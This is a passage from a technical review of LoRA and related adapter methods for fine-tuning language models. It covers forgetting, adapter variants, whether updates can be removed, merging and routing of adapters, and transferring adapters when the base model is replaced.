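where π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, π(y) is the trained model's probability, and the sum covers all possible answers. It is zero if the probabilities are identical. In a small experiment with images, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for 34 to 58%. In the language models it accounted for 71%. A sevenfold difference in weight movement, like the one Verma measured, is therefore weak evidence about forgetting.

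The image experiment also suggests why reinforcement learning has this advantage. The network had to label images of digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Supervised training made the network copy one arbitrary choice of labels, while reinforcement learning let it keep the correct labels it already tended to give. When supervised training instead used the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to give, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

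Forgetting, then, seems to depend most on whether the model learns from text it would plausibly have written itself, which researchers call on-policy data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion after ruling out other features of reinforcement learning, such as how it calculates the advantage. On-policy data also reduces forgetting in supervised training. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a series of tasks, which lowered its scores on earlier ones by an average of 13.93 points. Mixing in the model's own earlier outputs cut the drop to 0.65 points with a replay budget of 10%, and to 2.29 points with 1%.

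*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the difference. In a simplified classifier, supervised training also fits the style of the example answers, and this can disturb earlier predictions even when every example is correct. The proof covers only single-token answers, so this is a possible but unproven explanation for language models.

This work weakens the argument that companies need adapters to prevent forgetting. A dense update can retain old abilities if the company trains on the model's own outputs with a low learning rate. In reinforcement learning, where small adapters often match full fine-tuning anyway, there may be little forgetting to prevent. The strongest remaining case for LoRA is supervised training on text unlike the model's own, such as large amounts of code, where Biderman and colleagues found its clearest advantage.

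### Protection from keeping the base model

An unmerged adapter also leaves the base weights unchanged, so any loss of old abilities, however large, affects only answers given with the adapter attached. A company could use a coding adapter for programming requests and run the base model alone for everything else.

Detaching the adapter does not help when one request needs both the new skill and an old one. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, training raised a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model no longer followed instructions about the format of its answers. If an adapter caused the same loss, detaching it would restore the model's ability to follow those instructions but remove the improvement in mathematics.

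## Can richer adapter designs close the gap and still be detached?

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to LoRA, many of them meant to bring it closer to full fine-tuning. He et al. have put more than 50 variants into a single codebase. A company that wants separable updates needs both a better score and the ability to remove the update. Some of these designs make removal harder, and two well-known methods leave no separate update to remove.

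### Changing how training adjusts A and B

The simplest designs keep LoRA's two matrices and change only the scaling or the training steps. One of them, rsLoRA, divides by the square root of the rank instead of the rank:

W' = W + (α/√r)BA

When the rank r rises from 16 to 256, LoRA's multiplier falls by a factor of 16 and rsLoRA's by a factor of 4. rsLoRA divides by √r to keep the adapter's contribution early in training the same size at every rank. After a few plain gradient steps, B is roughly proportional to γGAᵀ, where γ is the multiplier and G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use, so the contribution γBA is roughly proportional to γ²GAᵀA. Since the size of AᵀA grows in proportion to r, the contribution stays the same size only if γ²r is constant, which requires γ to be proportional to 1/√r.

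This seems to contradict the finding that dividing by r gives all ranks nearly the same early learning curve, but the optimiser probably explains the difference. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's step so that it hardly depends on the size of the gradient. B then grows at a rate that does not depend on γ, so dividing by r is the right correction.

LoRA+ keeps LoRA's formula but gives B a learning rate 16 times as high as A's:

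A ← A − η · (gradient for A)
B ← B − 16η · (gradient for B)

The argument for it is that in very wide networks, changes to A and changes to B cannot both usefully affect the predictions if they share one learning rate.

A more elaborate method comes from Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2025), in *LoFT*. They try to make every LoRA step as close as possible to the step that full fine-tuning would take. LoFT changes only one of the two matrices at a time, which removes the unwanted product ΔB·ΔA. When it changes B, the weights move by

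ΔW = −ηGAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

The factors after G form a projection that keeps only the part of the gradient that the rows of A can express. The result is the closest change to −ηG that A allows. An ordinary LoRA step lacks this property. For example, doubling A and halving B leaves the model unchanged but alters LoRA's next step.

Adam also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. In LoRA, these averages refer to directions that have since moved, so LoFT converts them to the current directions at each step. At full rank, LoFT is identical to full fine-tuning with AdamW, a common version of Adam. LoFT needs up to 25.65% more memory than LoRA. Leaving out the conversion of the squares reduces the extra memory to below 6% and lowers the scores by only about 0.1%.

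All three methods produce ordinary A and B matrices, so a company can store, remove and serve the result like any other LoRA adapter.

### Starting from the base model's own weights

LoRA begins with B at zero, which slows the first steps. PiSSA instead fills both matrices with the strongest part of the base weights. It applies singular value decomposition to W, takes the r strongest directions and splits each one's strength evenly between the two starting matrices, B₀ and A₀. To keep the model's behaviour the same at the start, it subtracts their product from the base:

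W_res = W − B₀A₀
W' = W_res + BA

Training then changes B and A while W_res stays frozen, so the frozen matrix is not the original one. For example, suppose W is [4 0; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, and the rank is 1. The strongest direction has strength 4, so B₀ = [2; 0] and A₀ = [2 0]. Their product is [4 0; 0 0], which leaves W_res = [0 0; 0 1].

Suppose training ends with B = [2; 1] and A = [2 1]. Their product is [4 2; 2 1], and the adapted matrix W' is [4 2; 2 2]. Detaching the adapter from the stored base now leaves [0 0; 0 1], a damaged model without its strongest direction.

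The remedy is to describe the change relative to W:

W' − W = BA − B₀A₀ = [B −B₀][A; A₀]

In the example, the new thin matrices are [2 −2; 1 0] and [2 1; 2 0], and their product is [0 2; 2 1]. Adding this to the original W gives W' again. The converted file is an ordinary LoRA adapter of twice the rank, so a rank-16 PiSSA adapter becomes a rank-32 LoRA adapter. Removing it leaves W unchanged.

He et al. count this as a drawback, since the trained A and B are not enough without the starting values. The company should save A₀ and B₀ when training begins, because recomputing them from W later with an approximate decomposition might give slightly different values. MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest directions, and LoRA-GA, which starts from the first gradient, need the same precaution. NZLoRA, also called Init[AB], can start both matrices at small random values without any subtraction. The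 adapted model then begins training slightly different from the base, but the base itself never changes.

### Reaching a higher rank with few parameters

DoRA separates the size of each weight column from its direction. For column j, it computes

w'ⱼ = mⱼ · (wⱼ + δⱼ) / ‖wⱼ + δⱼ‖

where wⱼ is the column in the base matrix, δⱼ is the matching column of (α/r)BA, and the bars denote a vector's length. The trainable number mⱼ sets the new length and starts at the length of wⱼ. The designers of DoRA had noticed that LoRA tends to change size and direction together, while in full fine-tuning a larger change in one goes with a slightly smaller change in the other. The total change can have full rank even though BA does not. If BA stays at zero and training lengthens each column by a different percentage, the change is a rescaled copy of W.

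HiRA multiplies where LoRA adds:

W' = W + W ⊙ (α/r)BA

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two matrices entry by entry. If every entry of (α/r)BA is 0.1, that matrix has rank one, but it scales every weight up by 10%, so the change has the same rank as W. Like LoRA, HiRA stores only A and B, but it restricts the changes differently. They must follow the pattern of the existing weights, so a weight of zero can never change.

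QuanTA, a design from 2024, reaches full rank with a chain of small matrices. For a layer of width 4,096, the 4,096 input numbers can form a cube of 16 × 16 × 16. A matrix of 256 by 256 then mixes the numbers along two of the cube's three axes, a second does the same for another pair of axes, and a third for the remaining pair. Together they act like one large matrix T, and

W' = W + T − S

where S is a frozen copy of T's starting value, so that the change begins at zero. The three small matrices have 196,608 parameters, as many as a rank-24 LoRA adapter, yet T − S can have rank 4,096. The update is easy to remove if the engineer keeps S separate. If the engineer subtracts S from W in advance to save computation, the stored base differs from the original, as it does with PiSSA.

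The higher rank does not give these designs much more capacity in bits, because they have about as many parameters as LoRA. They could help with a task that needs weight changes in many directions, but they are unlikely to help when an adapter has too few parameters to store what it must learn.

Richer adapter designs can also take much longer to train. He et al. trained Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU and measured 4 hours 42 minutes for LoRA, 8 hours 10 minutes for HiRA and 9 hours 19 minutes for DoRA. DoRA also used 75% more memory than LoRA because their implementation builds the whole product BA at each layer. Recomputing intermediate results, a standard technique, brought DoRA's memory use close to LoRA's but raised its training time to more than 12 hours.

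### Writing into the base weights during training

ReLoRA reaches a high rank by training several LoRA adapters in turn. After each phase it merges the adapter into the weights, resets the optimiser and starts again with a new A and B. After N phases the weights are

W' = W + (α/r)(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_N A_N)

Each term has rank at most r, so the sum of N terms can reach rank Nr. Its rank may be lower, because later phases can reuse directions from earlier ones.

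In this example, W is again [4 0; 0 1], and each of two training phases adds a rank-1 update. The first adds [1 0; 0 0], so the stored matrix becomes [5 0; 0 1]. The second adds [0 0; 0 1], which gives [5 0; 0 2]. Removing the last adapter restores [5 0; 0 1], the model after the first phase, not the base. The total change, [1 0; 0 1], has rank 2, so no rank-1 adapter can reproduce it.

The company could avoid this by saving every A and B before merging. N pairs of rank r, placed side by side, form a single LoRA adapter of rank Nr. With the three to five merges at rank 8 that He and colleagues used, the combined rank would be at most 48, so the file would still be small. Over a long run with hundreds of merges, the file would be larger than the model. ReLoRA as published saves the changed weights, so it produces a dense update.

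GaLore has no adapter at any point. It computes the full gradient G, compresses it with a thin matrix P made from the gradient's strongest directions, and lets the optimiser work on the compressed version:

R = PᵀG
W ← W − ηP · Adam(R)

This saves memory because Adam's running averages are the size of R instead of W. If P never changed, the total change to W would be P times another thin matrix, which is an adapter of rank r. But GaLore recomputes P at intervals to follow the gradient. Steps taken with different versions of P add up in W, so after enough steps the total change can have full rank.

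### Which updates can a company remove?

The table compares the designs, assuming the company has kept an untouched copy of the original base. "Full" means the full rank of the matrix. Serving software made for LoRA can run an update unmerged only if the update is a product of two thin matrices.

| Design | Highest rank of the total change | What the company stores | Does removal restore the base exactly? | Does ordinary LoRA serving software run it unmerged? |
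|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rsLoRA, LoRA+, LoFT | r | A, B and the multiplier | Yes | Yes |
| PiSSA | 2r | Trained and starting A and B | Yes, after conversion | Yes, after conversion |
| DoRA | Full | A, B and one length per column | Yes | Only with support for rescaling |
| HiRA | Full | A and B | Yes | No, it needs its own code |
| QuanTA | Full | The small matrices and their starting values | Yes, if S is kept separate | No, it needs its own code |
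| ReLoRA | Nr, up to full | The whole changed model | No, unless every A and B was saved | No, unless every A and B was saved |
| GaLore | Full | The whole changed model | No, the company must reload the old model | No |

An adapter can therefore make high-rank changes and still be removable. DoRA, HiRA and QuanTA can all make full-rank changes without modifying the base model, but they don't use a format that existing software already supports.

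### Do the richer designs learn more?

Published results for these variants are hard to compare because models, datasets and tests differ so much between papers. Li and colleagues therefore focus their survey on mechanisms.

LoFT has some of the largest reported gains. Tastan and colleagues trained three Llama models on eight combined sets of commonsense questions and tested them on each set separately. The table shows the average accuracy in percent at rank 16.

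| Model | LoRA | DoRA | LoFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 73.57 | 71.11 | 76.08 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 68.69 | 79.71 | 80.46 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 84.97 | 84.96 | 85.63 |

LoFT's 12-point lead over LoRA on LLaMA2-7B probably reflects a poor LoRA run more than an advantage of LoFT. That run scored 50.09% on a set of yes-or-no questions, no better than guessing, and its overall score was lower than LoRA's on the older LLaMA-7B. LoFT's lead on LLaMA-7B at rank 4 was even larger, but DoRA scored close to zero on some of the tests. These scores suggest that training failed under the chosen settings, not that LoRA or DoRA reached the limit of what it could learn. On LLaMA3-8B, where no scores pointed to failed training, LoFT led by 0.66 points.

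On four image-classification datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 75.86%, LoRA 75.46% and LoFT 76.12%. LoFT closed the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but that gap was only 0.4 points. On an artificial problem whose solution had rank 8, LoFT kept up with full fine-tuning and LoRA fell behind. All the methods used a learning rate that suited full fine-tuning but is usually far too low for LoRA, so the test does not show that a well-tuned LoRA would do worse. LoFT's ability to work at that rate is still useful, because an engineer could keep existing settings.

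Lee and colleagues tested whether such gains remain after searching for the best learning rate for each method. They compared plain LoRA with nine variants, including PiSSA, DoRA, RandLoRA and LoFT. On Qwen3-0.6B, trained on mathematics at rank 128 with three runs per setting, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other.

They then tested four of the variants (PiSSA, MiLoRA, Init[AB] and DoRA) on larger models. The best and worst methods differed by 0.43 points on mathematics and 1.75 on code for Llama-2-7B, and by 1.81 on mathematics for Llama-2-13B. On the 13B model, no variant beat LoRA by more than 0.61 points, so most of the 1.81-point difference came from variants that did worse than LoRA.

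Their results for Gemma-3-1B show how comparing methods at a single learning rate can make the wrong one look best. The table gives percent accuracy on mathematics at a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 |

Testing only the lowest of these rates would suggest that PiSSA improves on LoRA by half, while testing only the highest would suggest that LoRA is clearly better. The two methods' best scores differ by 0.22 points.

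Lee and colleagues attribute the different learning rates to the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where the curvature is high, a large step overshoots, so the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the greatest curvature in any direction. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA's starting point had about ten times the curvature of LoRA's, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower. This may also be relevant to PiSSA's collapse in reinforcement learning, where Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method.

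Small differences between ranks remained after tuning. On Gemma, DoRA beat LoRA by up to 1.1 points at rank 8. PiSSA was up to 1.67 points worse than LoRA at low ranks and slightly better at rank 128 and above. With three runs each, some of these differences could be due to chance.

There is less evidence against LoFT than against the older variants, because Lee and colleagues tuned it only on the two smallest models. One of those tests used commonsense questions at rank 4, close to the setting of LoFT's largest reported gains. All ten methods scored about 37%, but random guessing would average roughly 35% on the eight kinds of question, so the methods may have tied because none had learned much.

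He et al. reached a similar conclusion after testing 20 LoRA variants in more than 3,000 experiments. For their main test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 math examples at rank 8, using eight learning rates. At the lowest learning rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on GSM8K and LoRA scored 52.82%. When each method used its best learning rate, the top variant, LoRA+, scored 75.59% and LoRA scored 75.51%, a difference of one problem. On code, only RandLoRA and RaSA, which shares part of each adapter between layers, beat LoRA, and only slightly.

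RaSA also had the clearest lead on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, scoring 81.37% compared with 79.66% for LoRA. More than half of that lead came from one small test, WNLI, on which RaSA scored 56.34%. Many runs whose training had plainly failed got exactly that score, apparently by always giving the same answer. He and colleagues used only one random seed, so they cannot tell how much of any small lead is luck.

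Raising the rank of plain LoRA improved scores more than changing the design did. Increasing the rank from 8 to 128 raised LoRA's best score from 75.51% to 76.57% on GSM8K and from 48.02% to 51.30% on HumanEval. At rank 128, rsLoRA scored lower than LoRA on GSM8K (75.66%) and higher on HumanEval (51.60%). LoRA with α left at 16 reached 76.12% on GSM8K when the learning rate was five times higher, so tuning the learning rate can provide much of the benefit of better scaling.

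These two studies compared variants with LoRA, not with full fine-tuning. They also used training sets of at most a few hundred thousand short examples, where well-tuned LoRA performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning. A design that reaches a higher rank could still help on billions of tokens of unfamiliar text or on long reasoning traces, where LoRA has fallen clearly behind, but neither study tested this. Lee and colleagues also mention LoRA-One, a variant outside their comparison, with a reported gain of about 2% after a thorough search over learning rates.

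A company therefore has little reason to try a richer adapter design before it has tuned plain LoRA and raised its rank. Staying with plain LoRA also keeps the update in the simplest removable form.

### Storing a dense update as a difference

One objection to the search for better adapters is that a company that keeps the old weights can fully fine-tune the model and store the difference, ΔW = W' − W, in a separate file. Running the model without that file restores the base exactly. The update is therefore separable but need not be low-rank, and the model gives up no capability during training.

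The objection is correct. The capability gap comes from low rank, or from training through two thin matrices, not from keeping updates separate. But the full difference between the tuned and original weights is large, taking 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits per weight.

Compression can reduce this a great deal, because the difference usually needs less precision than the weights. BitDelta, a method from 2024, keeps only the sign of each change and one common size per matrix:

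ΔW ≈ a · sign(ΔW)

The value of a that minimizes squared error is the average absolute change. For example, the difference [0.3 −0.1; 0.2 0.2] becomes [0.2 −0.2; 0.2 0.2]. The method then adjusts a for each matrix so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the fully fine-tuned one. Its developers reported little loss of quality on models with up to 70 billion weights. DeltaZip, a system for serving many fully fine-tuned models from one base, instead sets many entries of the difference to zero and stores the rest at low precision. PHLoRA reduces the difference to a low-rank adapter after training.

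At one bit per weight, the difference between the fine-tuned and base versions of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 16.8 million bits. A rank-128 LoRA adapter stored at 16 bits per parameter takes exactly the same space. A rank-16 adapter is one-eighth that size, and a rank-256 adapter is twice that size. A compressed dense update could therefore be smaller than an adapter for tasks that seem to need rank 256.

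A low-rank adapter still has some advantages. The company stores the same adapter that it trained and tested, whereas compressing a difference slightly changes the model, so the company has to test it again. A difference may also compress less well after long continued pretraining than after light instruction tuning. Ordinary LoRA software can run the adapter unmerged, while a dense difference needs a special serving system. Training an adapter also takes less memory, since the optimiser keeps no running averages for the frozen weights.

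Low rank also helps an examiner because it limits how many directions an adapter can read and change in each matrix, even if those directions are hard to interpret. A dense difference has no such limit, and one-bit compression does not necessarily lower its rank.

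## What happens when many adapters accumulate over a model's life?

A company that keeps every update in its own adapter might train one rank-16 adapter a week on all the layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. Each adapter has about 40 million parameters, so after two years the company would have 104 adapters with about 4.2 billion parameters in total, 60% as many as the base model. After about three and a half years, the adapters would have as many parameters as the base model.

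Disk space is cheap, so the harder problem is making the updates work together. If all 104 adapters act on one matrix, the total change is

ΔW = (α/r)(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B₁₀₄A₁₀₄)

In a matrix 4,096 wide, this sum can have a rank of up to 1,664 (104 × 16). If every update needs 16 directions to itself, the matrix has room for only 256 updates, or just under five years' worth. With rank-1 adapters, which often sufficed for reinforcement learning, it would have room for 4,096 updates.

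The company could still train adapters after the 256th, but each new one would have to share directions with earlier ones.

### Four ways to manage the adapters

| Method | What can go wrong | How the company removes one update |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the adapters apart and choose one for each request | The system picks the wrong adapter, or the request needs several | Deletes that adapter |
| Run several adapters at once | Their changes interfere with each other | Switches that adapter off, which leaves a combination that may be untested |
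| Merge the adapters into one | They interfere, and averaging weakens each update | Repeats the merge without it, if the original adapters still exist |
| Fold each adapter into the base before training the next | The model loses earlier abilities | Subtracts a saved copy of the adapter, or reloads an old checkpoint and redoes every later update |

Removal works as the table describes only if the company trained each adapter independently, because an adapter trained on top of earlier ones depends on them. Suppose the base model gives an answer a score of 10, and the January update should raise it to 12 and the February update to 15. If the company trains the February adapter with the January one switched on, the February adapter learns to add 3. The two together give 15, but removing the January adapter leaves 13.

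If the company instead trains the February adapter on the base model alone, the adapter learns to add 5. Removing the January adapter now does no harm, but running both gives 17. Effects in a real network don't add up this neatly, but the same trade-off applies. Training Δ₂ on top of an earlier change Δ₁ lowers the loss of W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, but doesn't directly lower the loss of W + Δ₂, the model left after removing Δ₁.

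### Choosing one adapter for each request

Back and colleagues tested whether several small adapters can store more facts than one large adapter with the same total number of parameters. They split a 64,000-token version of their PhoneBook dataset into eight parts and trained a rank-4 adapter on each. When the system always used the right adapter, the eight adapters stayed accurate, while a single rank-32 adapter trained on all the data performed poorly. As in their smaller tests, the large adapter's poor performance more likely came from insufficient training than from a lack of capacity.

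Choosing the right adapter was difficult. Back and colleagues trained a separate adapter on each of 15 recent machine-learning papers and asked 450 questions about them. For each question, a program called a router compared a vector representing the question with vectors representing the papers and picked the adapter for the closest match. With this router, the separate adapters did worse than one adapter trained on all 15 papers. Three other kinds of router, tested on longer documents, were no more reliable overall.

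Routing worked much better in *CoDe-LoRA* (Liu, Fang and He, 2026), which trained T5, an older Google model, on a standard sequence of 15 language tasks, such as judging film reviews and sorting news by topic. For each task, the router stores the average of the frozen base model's vectors for ten training examples. It then sends each request to the adapter for the task whose average is most similar to the request's vector. Separate adapters with this router averaged 76.5%, compared with 77.5% when the system always chose the correct adapter.

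The two results probably differ because the adapters' subjects were easy to tell apart in one case (film reviews and news stories) and similar in the other (machine-learning papers). Weekly updates about recent events may be closer to the second case.

Some requests also need more than one adapter. Back and colleagues split stories into chunks, trained a rank-4 adapter on each chunk and asked questions that often drew on several parts of a story. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter for the best-matching chunk scored 20.0 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Merging the adapters for the three best-matching chunks raised the score to 22.4, but a single rank-16 adapter trained on the whole story scored 27.1.

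Liu and colleagues also gave their system a shared adapter to use when the router is unsure. This raised the average to 79.1%, higher than perfect routing achieved without the shared adapter. The full method also recalibrates the scores of possible answers, which may explain part of the gain. Because the shared adapter contains something from every task, deleting one task's own adapter no longer removes that task's whole update.

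### Merging adapters trained separately

The simplest way to merge adapters is to add up their changes. When Back and colleagues added three adapters at full strength, performance collapsed, because each had been trained on the base model without the others. Dividing the sum by three recovered most of the lost performance. But averaging weakens each update as more adapters are added, and with 104 adapters each would have less than 1% of its original strength.

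TIES, a more selective method, drops the smallest changes from each adapter. For each remaining weight, it finds whether the increases or the decreases are larger in total, then averages only the changes in that direction. Merging the router's three best matches with TIES brought the score on the machine-learning papers close to the single adapter's.

Merging reduced quality even when the system had exactly the adapters it needed. Back and colleagues tested it on questions about one to five papers, merging the adapters for those papers. Performance fell with each adapter added.

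In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) tested adapters that different people had published for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They merged four of these, which had been trained for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.7 | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| All four adapters at full strength | 60.3 | 44.5 | 14.2 |
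| All four at half strength | 70.5 | 56.1 | 17.0 |
| TIES | 71.2 | 54.3 | 17.2 |

Adding the adapters at full strength lowered the model's score by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on HumanEval. At half strength, the merged model scored within the margin of error of the base model on GSM8K, but it still solved about 11 fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems.

These results are weak evidence that half-strength merging preserves updates, because the adapters had improved the model little to begin with. Tested alone, the mathematics adapter added only one point on MATH-500, and the code adapter lowered the HumanEval score by three points. Halving a mostly harmful change will bring the model closer to the base and improve its scores.

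The loss on GSM8K may also come from the individual adapters rather than from interference between them. Used alone, the code, mathematics and general adapters lowered the score by about 2.2, 4.7 and 5.3 points, and the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. Together these effects make a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly the loss from the full-strength merge. A company could therefore avoid much of this damage by testing each adapter alone and rejecting any that harm existing abilities.

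### Giving each update its own directions

*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) introduced O-LoRA, a method that tries to prevent interference during training. It freezes the earlier adapters and trains each new one in directions at right angles (orthogonal) to theirs. In the version that *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) describes, the new adapter t should satisfy

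BᵢᵀBₜ = 0 for every earlier adapter i

so that no two adapters write to the same output directions. The training program adds the squared size of BᵢᵀBₜ to the loss, which discourages overlap without forbidding it. Liu and colleagues state the rule for A instead, which separates the input directions that the adapters read. Either way, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has room for 256 adapters of rank 16.

Orthogonal adapters can still interfere with each other. The vector for a request about an old task usually has some component along the new adapter's input directions, so the new adapter changes the answer somewhat. Later layers then mix the effects of all the adapters.

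Critics of O-LoRA object that forcing adapters apart wastes capacity when tasks are related. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChainLoRA* that if a company split one task into two training stages, O-LoRA would force the second stage into new directions even though the task had not changed. Weekly updates are often related like this, for example when two correct the same fault.

Liu and colleagues give a formula for what separation discards. Let ΔW* be the update that training would produce without the rule, and let P be the projection onto the input directions that earlier adapters use. The discarded share is

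ρ = ‖ΔW*P‖² / ‖ΔW*‖²

where the bars denote the size of a matrix, calculated from the sum of its squared entries. If ρ is 0.3, separation removes 30% of the update's squared size.

When T5 was trained without the O-LoRA penalty, 5.05–5.63% of each update lay in directions that earlier adapters used. With the penalty, the share was 0.47–0.64%. Removing the penalty raised the average score on the next task, measured before the model had trained on it, from 43.70 to 49.45. That is a large gain from a small overlap, but it comes from one task order and one random seed, so the true effect could be smaller.

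The penalty may still be worthwhile because it can reduce forgetting. After the 15-task sequence, O-LoRA on T5 averaged 69.6%, compared with 61.2% for a method that adds a new adapter for each task without separating their directions. The benefit was much smaller on Llama-2-7B-chat (73.5% compared with 72.5%).

Other researchers separate only part of each update. *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning* (2026) gives each adapter one branch for directions that matter across tasks and another for directions that the new task uses but earlier tasks rarely used. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) finds that one set of shared directions can approximate many adapters. If this also holds for real updates, 104 adapters might need far fewer than 1,664 directions. But the method recalculates the shared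 directions as tasks arrive, so the updates would no longer be fully independent.

### One adapter for everything

Qiao and Mahdavi (2025), in *Merge before Forget*, avoid a growing collection by keeping a single merged adapter. Their method, SLAO, starts each new task from the adapter trained on the previous one. After training on task i, it takes the new A as it is and blends the new B into the merged one:

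B_merged ← B_merged + (1/√i)(Bᵢ − B_merged)

Storage stays constant no matter how many tasks are added. By this formula, though, the B trained on the first task has a direct weight of less than 0.1% after 15 tasks. Knowledge from the first task survives mostly because each later adapter began as a modified copy of the one before. When Qiao and Mahdavi instead started every task from a fresh adapter, average accuracy over the 15 tasks fell from 74.8% to 59.6%.

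This copying also makes it impractical to remove a single update. Each new B contains traces of every earlier task, so the company has no separate file for any one update. To undo the fifth update, it would have to reload the adapter saved before it and repeat all the later training.

ChainLoRA saves each task's update and merges the updates at the end. The merge combines a shared set of input directions with a correction for each task. It averaged 75.5% on the 15 tasks, compared with 67.6% for a plain average of the updates. But each task starts from the previous task's input directions, and the model trains with the merged earlier updates active, so deleting one saved update would leave later ones without the changes they were trained to work with.

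The table compares average accuracy, in percent, after the same 15 tasks. The scores for each model come from different papers in some cases.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-chat | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Train one adapter on each task in turn | 68.7 | 1.4 |
| Add a new adapter for each task and freeze the old ones | 72.5 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 73.5 | 69.6 |
| SLAO | 74.8 | – |
| ChainLoRA | 75.5 | – |
| Separate adapters with a router | – | 76.5 |
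| Train on all tasks together | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| SAPT-LoRA, which also trains on generated examples of old tasks | 81.9 | – |

On Llama-2-7B-chat, the two merging methods came within about 3 points of training on all the tasks together. SAPT-LoRA did better than both, so a company that can generate or keep examples of earlier tasks may gain more from using them than from a better merging method.

ChainLoRA's lead over SLAO is too small to show which is better. Yin and colleagues left SLAO out of their comparison. On SuperNI, a more varied set of tasks, SLAO scored higher than ChainLoRA, 37.2 to 33.8.

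Averages can also hide the complete loss of one task. In one SuperNI sequence, ChainLoRA learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews as its second task but scored zero on it by the sixth. On Llama-2-13B-chat, accuracy at sorting questions by topic fell from 74.9% to 54.0% after one more task. A company that merges its updates would need to retest every earlier update after each merge.

Folding adapters into the base has a similar weakness, as RoBERTa's rapid forgetting after repeated merges showed.

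### Fifteen tasks and two years of updates

The longest sequence in these comparisons is 15 tasks, which would cover less than four months of weekly updates. Fifteen adapters form 105 pairs that could interfere, and the 104 adapters from two years of weekly updates would form 5,356. Back and colleagues merged at most five adapters, and Aharon and colleagues worked mainly with four.

The tests also use only a small share of a large model's directions. Fifteen rank-16 adapters would use at most 240 of the 4,096 directions in a matrix. Models that lost tasks after a few updates therefore did so while most directions were still unused, and interference between particular updates is a more immediate danger than the limit of 256 adapters.

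Real updates would differ from these tasks in kind as well as number. Most of the 15 tasks are short classification problems with 1,000 training examples per class, and none corrects an earlier one. A deployed model might need to learn a company's new price list in March and replace it in June. Back and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully test continual updating, and suggest daily news as a next step.

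The scores in these studies measure how well a model keeps everything it has learned, but not how removing one update affects the others. That effect matters most to a company that chose adapters so it could undo changes.

### When the company replaces the base model

Many companies will replace the base model before accumulating 256 updates. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple's on-device model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. An adapter is a learned change to one particular set of weights, so it may not fit the next model at all. When Alibaba moved from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, for example, it cut the number of layers from 36 to 32, redesigned three quarters of the attention layers and changed the vocabulary.

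An old adapter can lower accuracy even when it still loads on a newer model. Chen and colleagues trained personal adapters on Qwen3-4B to predict how 19 people would tag films, then moved them to a further-trained version of the model with the same structure. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points compared with the old model and its adapter, and 23% of the previously correct answers changed. When Aharon and colleagues added an adapter made for Llama 3 to their four adapters for Llama 3.1, the GSM8K score fell by another 23 points.

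When a base model is updated, the performance an existing adapter loses depends on the kind of update. *ReLoRA* (2026), unrelated to the older method of the same name, found this by attaching an existing adapter to several updated versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

The most reliable solution is to retrain the adapter on its original data. In the film-tagging test, retraining on the new Qwen3.5 models gave scores more than 2 points higher than those of the old models. A company that keeps its training data can do this for every update, but two years of weekly updates would require 104 training runs and a new round of tests.

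Some researchers try to convert the old adapter's weights directly. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the main directions of two language models and transfers the adapter between them without training or data. *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts adapters to directions that the base model already uses, so that they transfer more easily to related models. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) converts existing adapters. The last two papers demonstrate their methods on image generators. Chen and colleagues tried a different published conversion method on an upgrade of Microsoft's Phi model, and it performed poorly.

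The Heirloom method transfers the adapter's behaviour instead of its weights. The old model, with its adapter attached, assigns a probability to each possible tag for films the person has tagged before. A new adapter on the new model then learns to reproduce those probabilities. The two models can have different structures and vocabularies, and the method doesn't need the person's original tags.

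Across three upgrades to a new model generation, Heirloom kept the old models' accuracy and came within 1.7 points of retraining on the original tags. For the 4-billion-weight model, the transfer took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of its battery. Heirloom was less successful at writing headlines in a person's style, where retraining did better.

Film tagging is an easy case because it has only 15 possible answers. An update that teaches a model to reason or write code affects far more of its behaviour, and the company would need a much wider range of prompts to transfer it. The new adapter may also reproduce the old one's faults.

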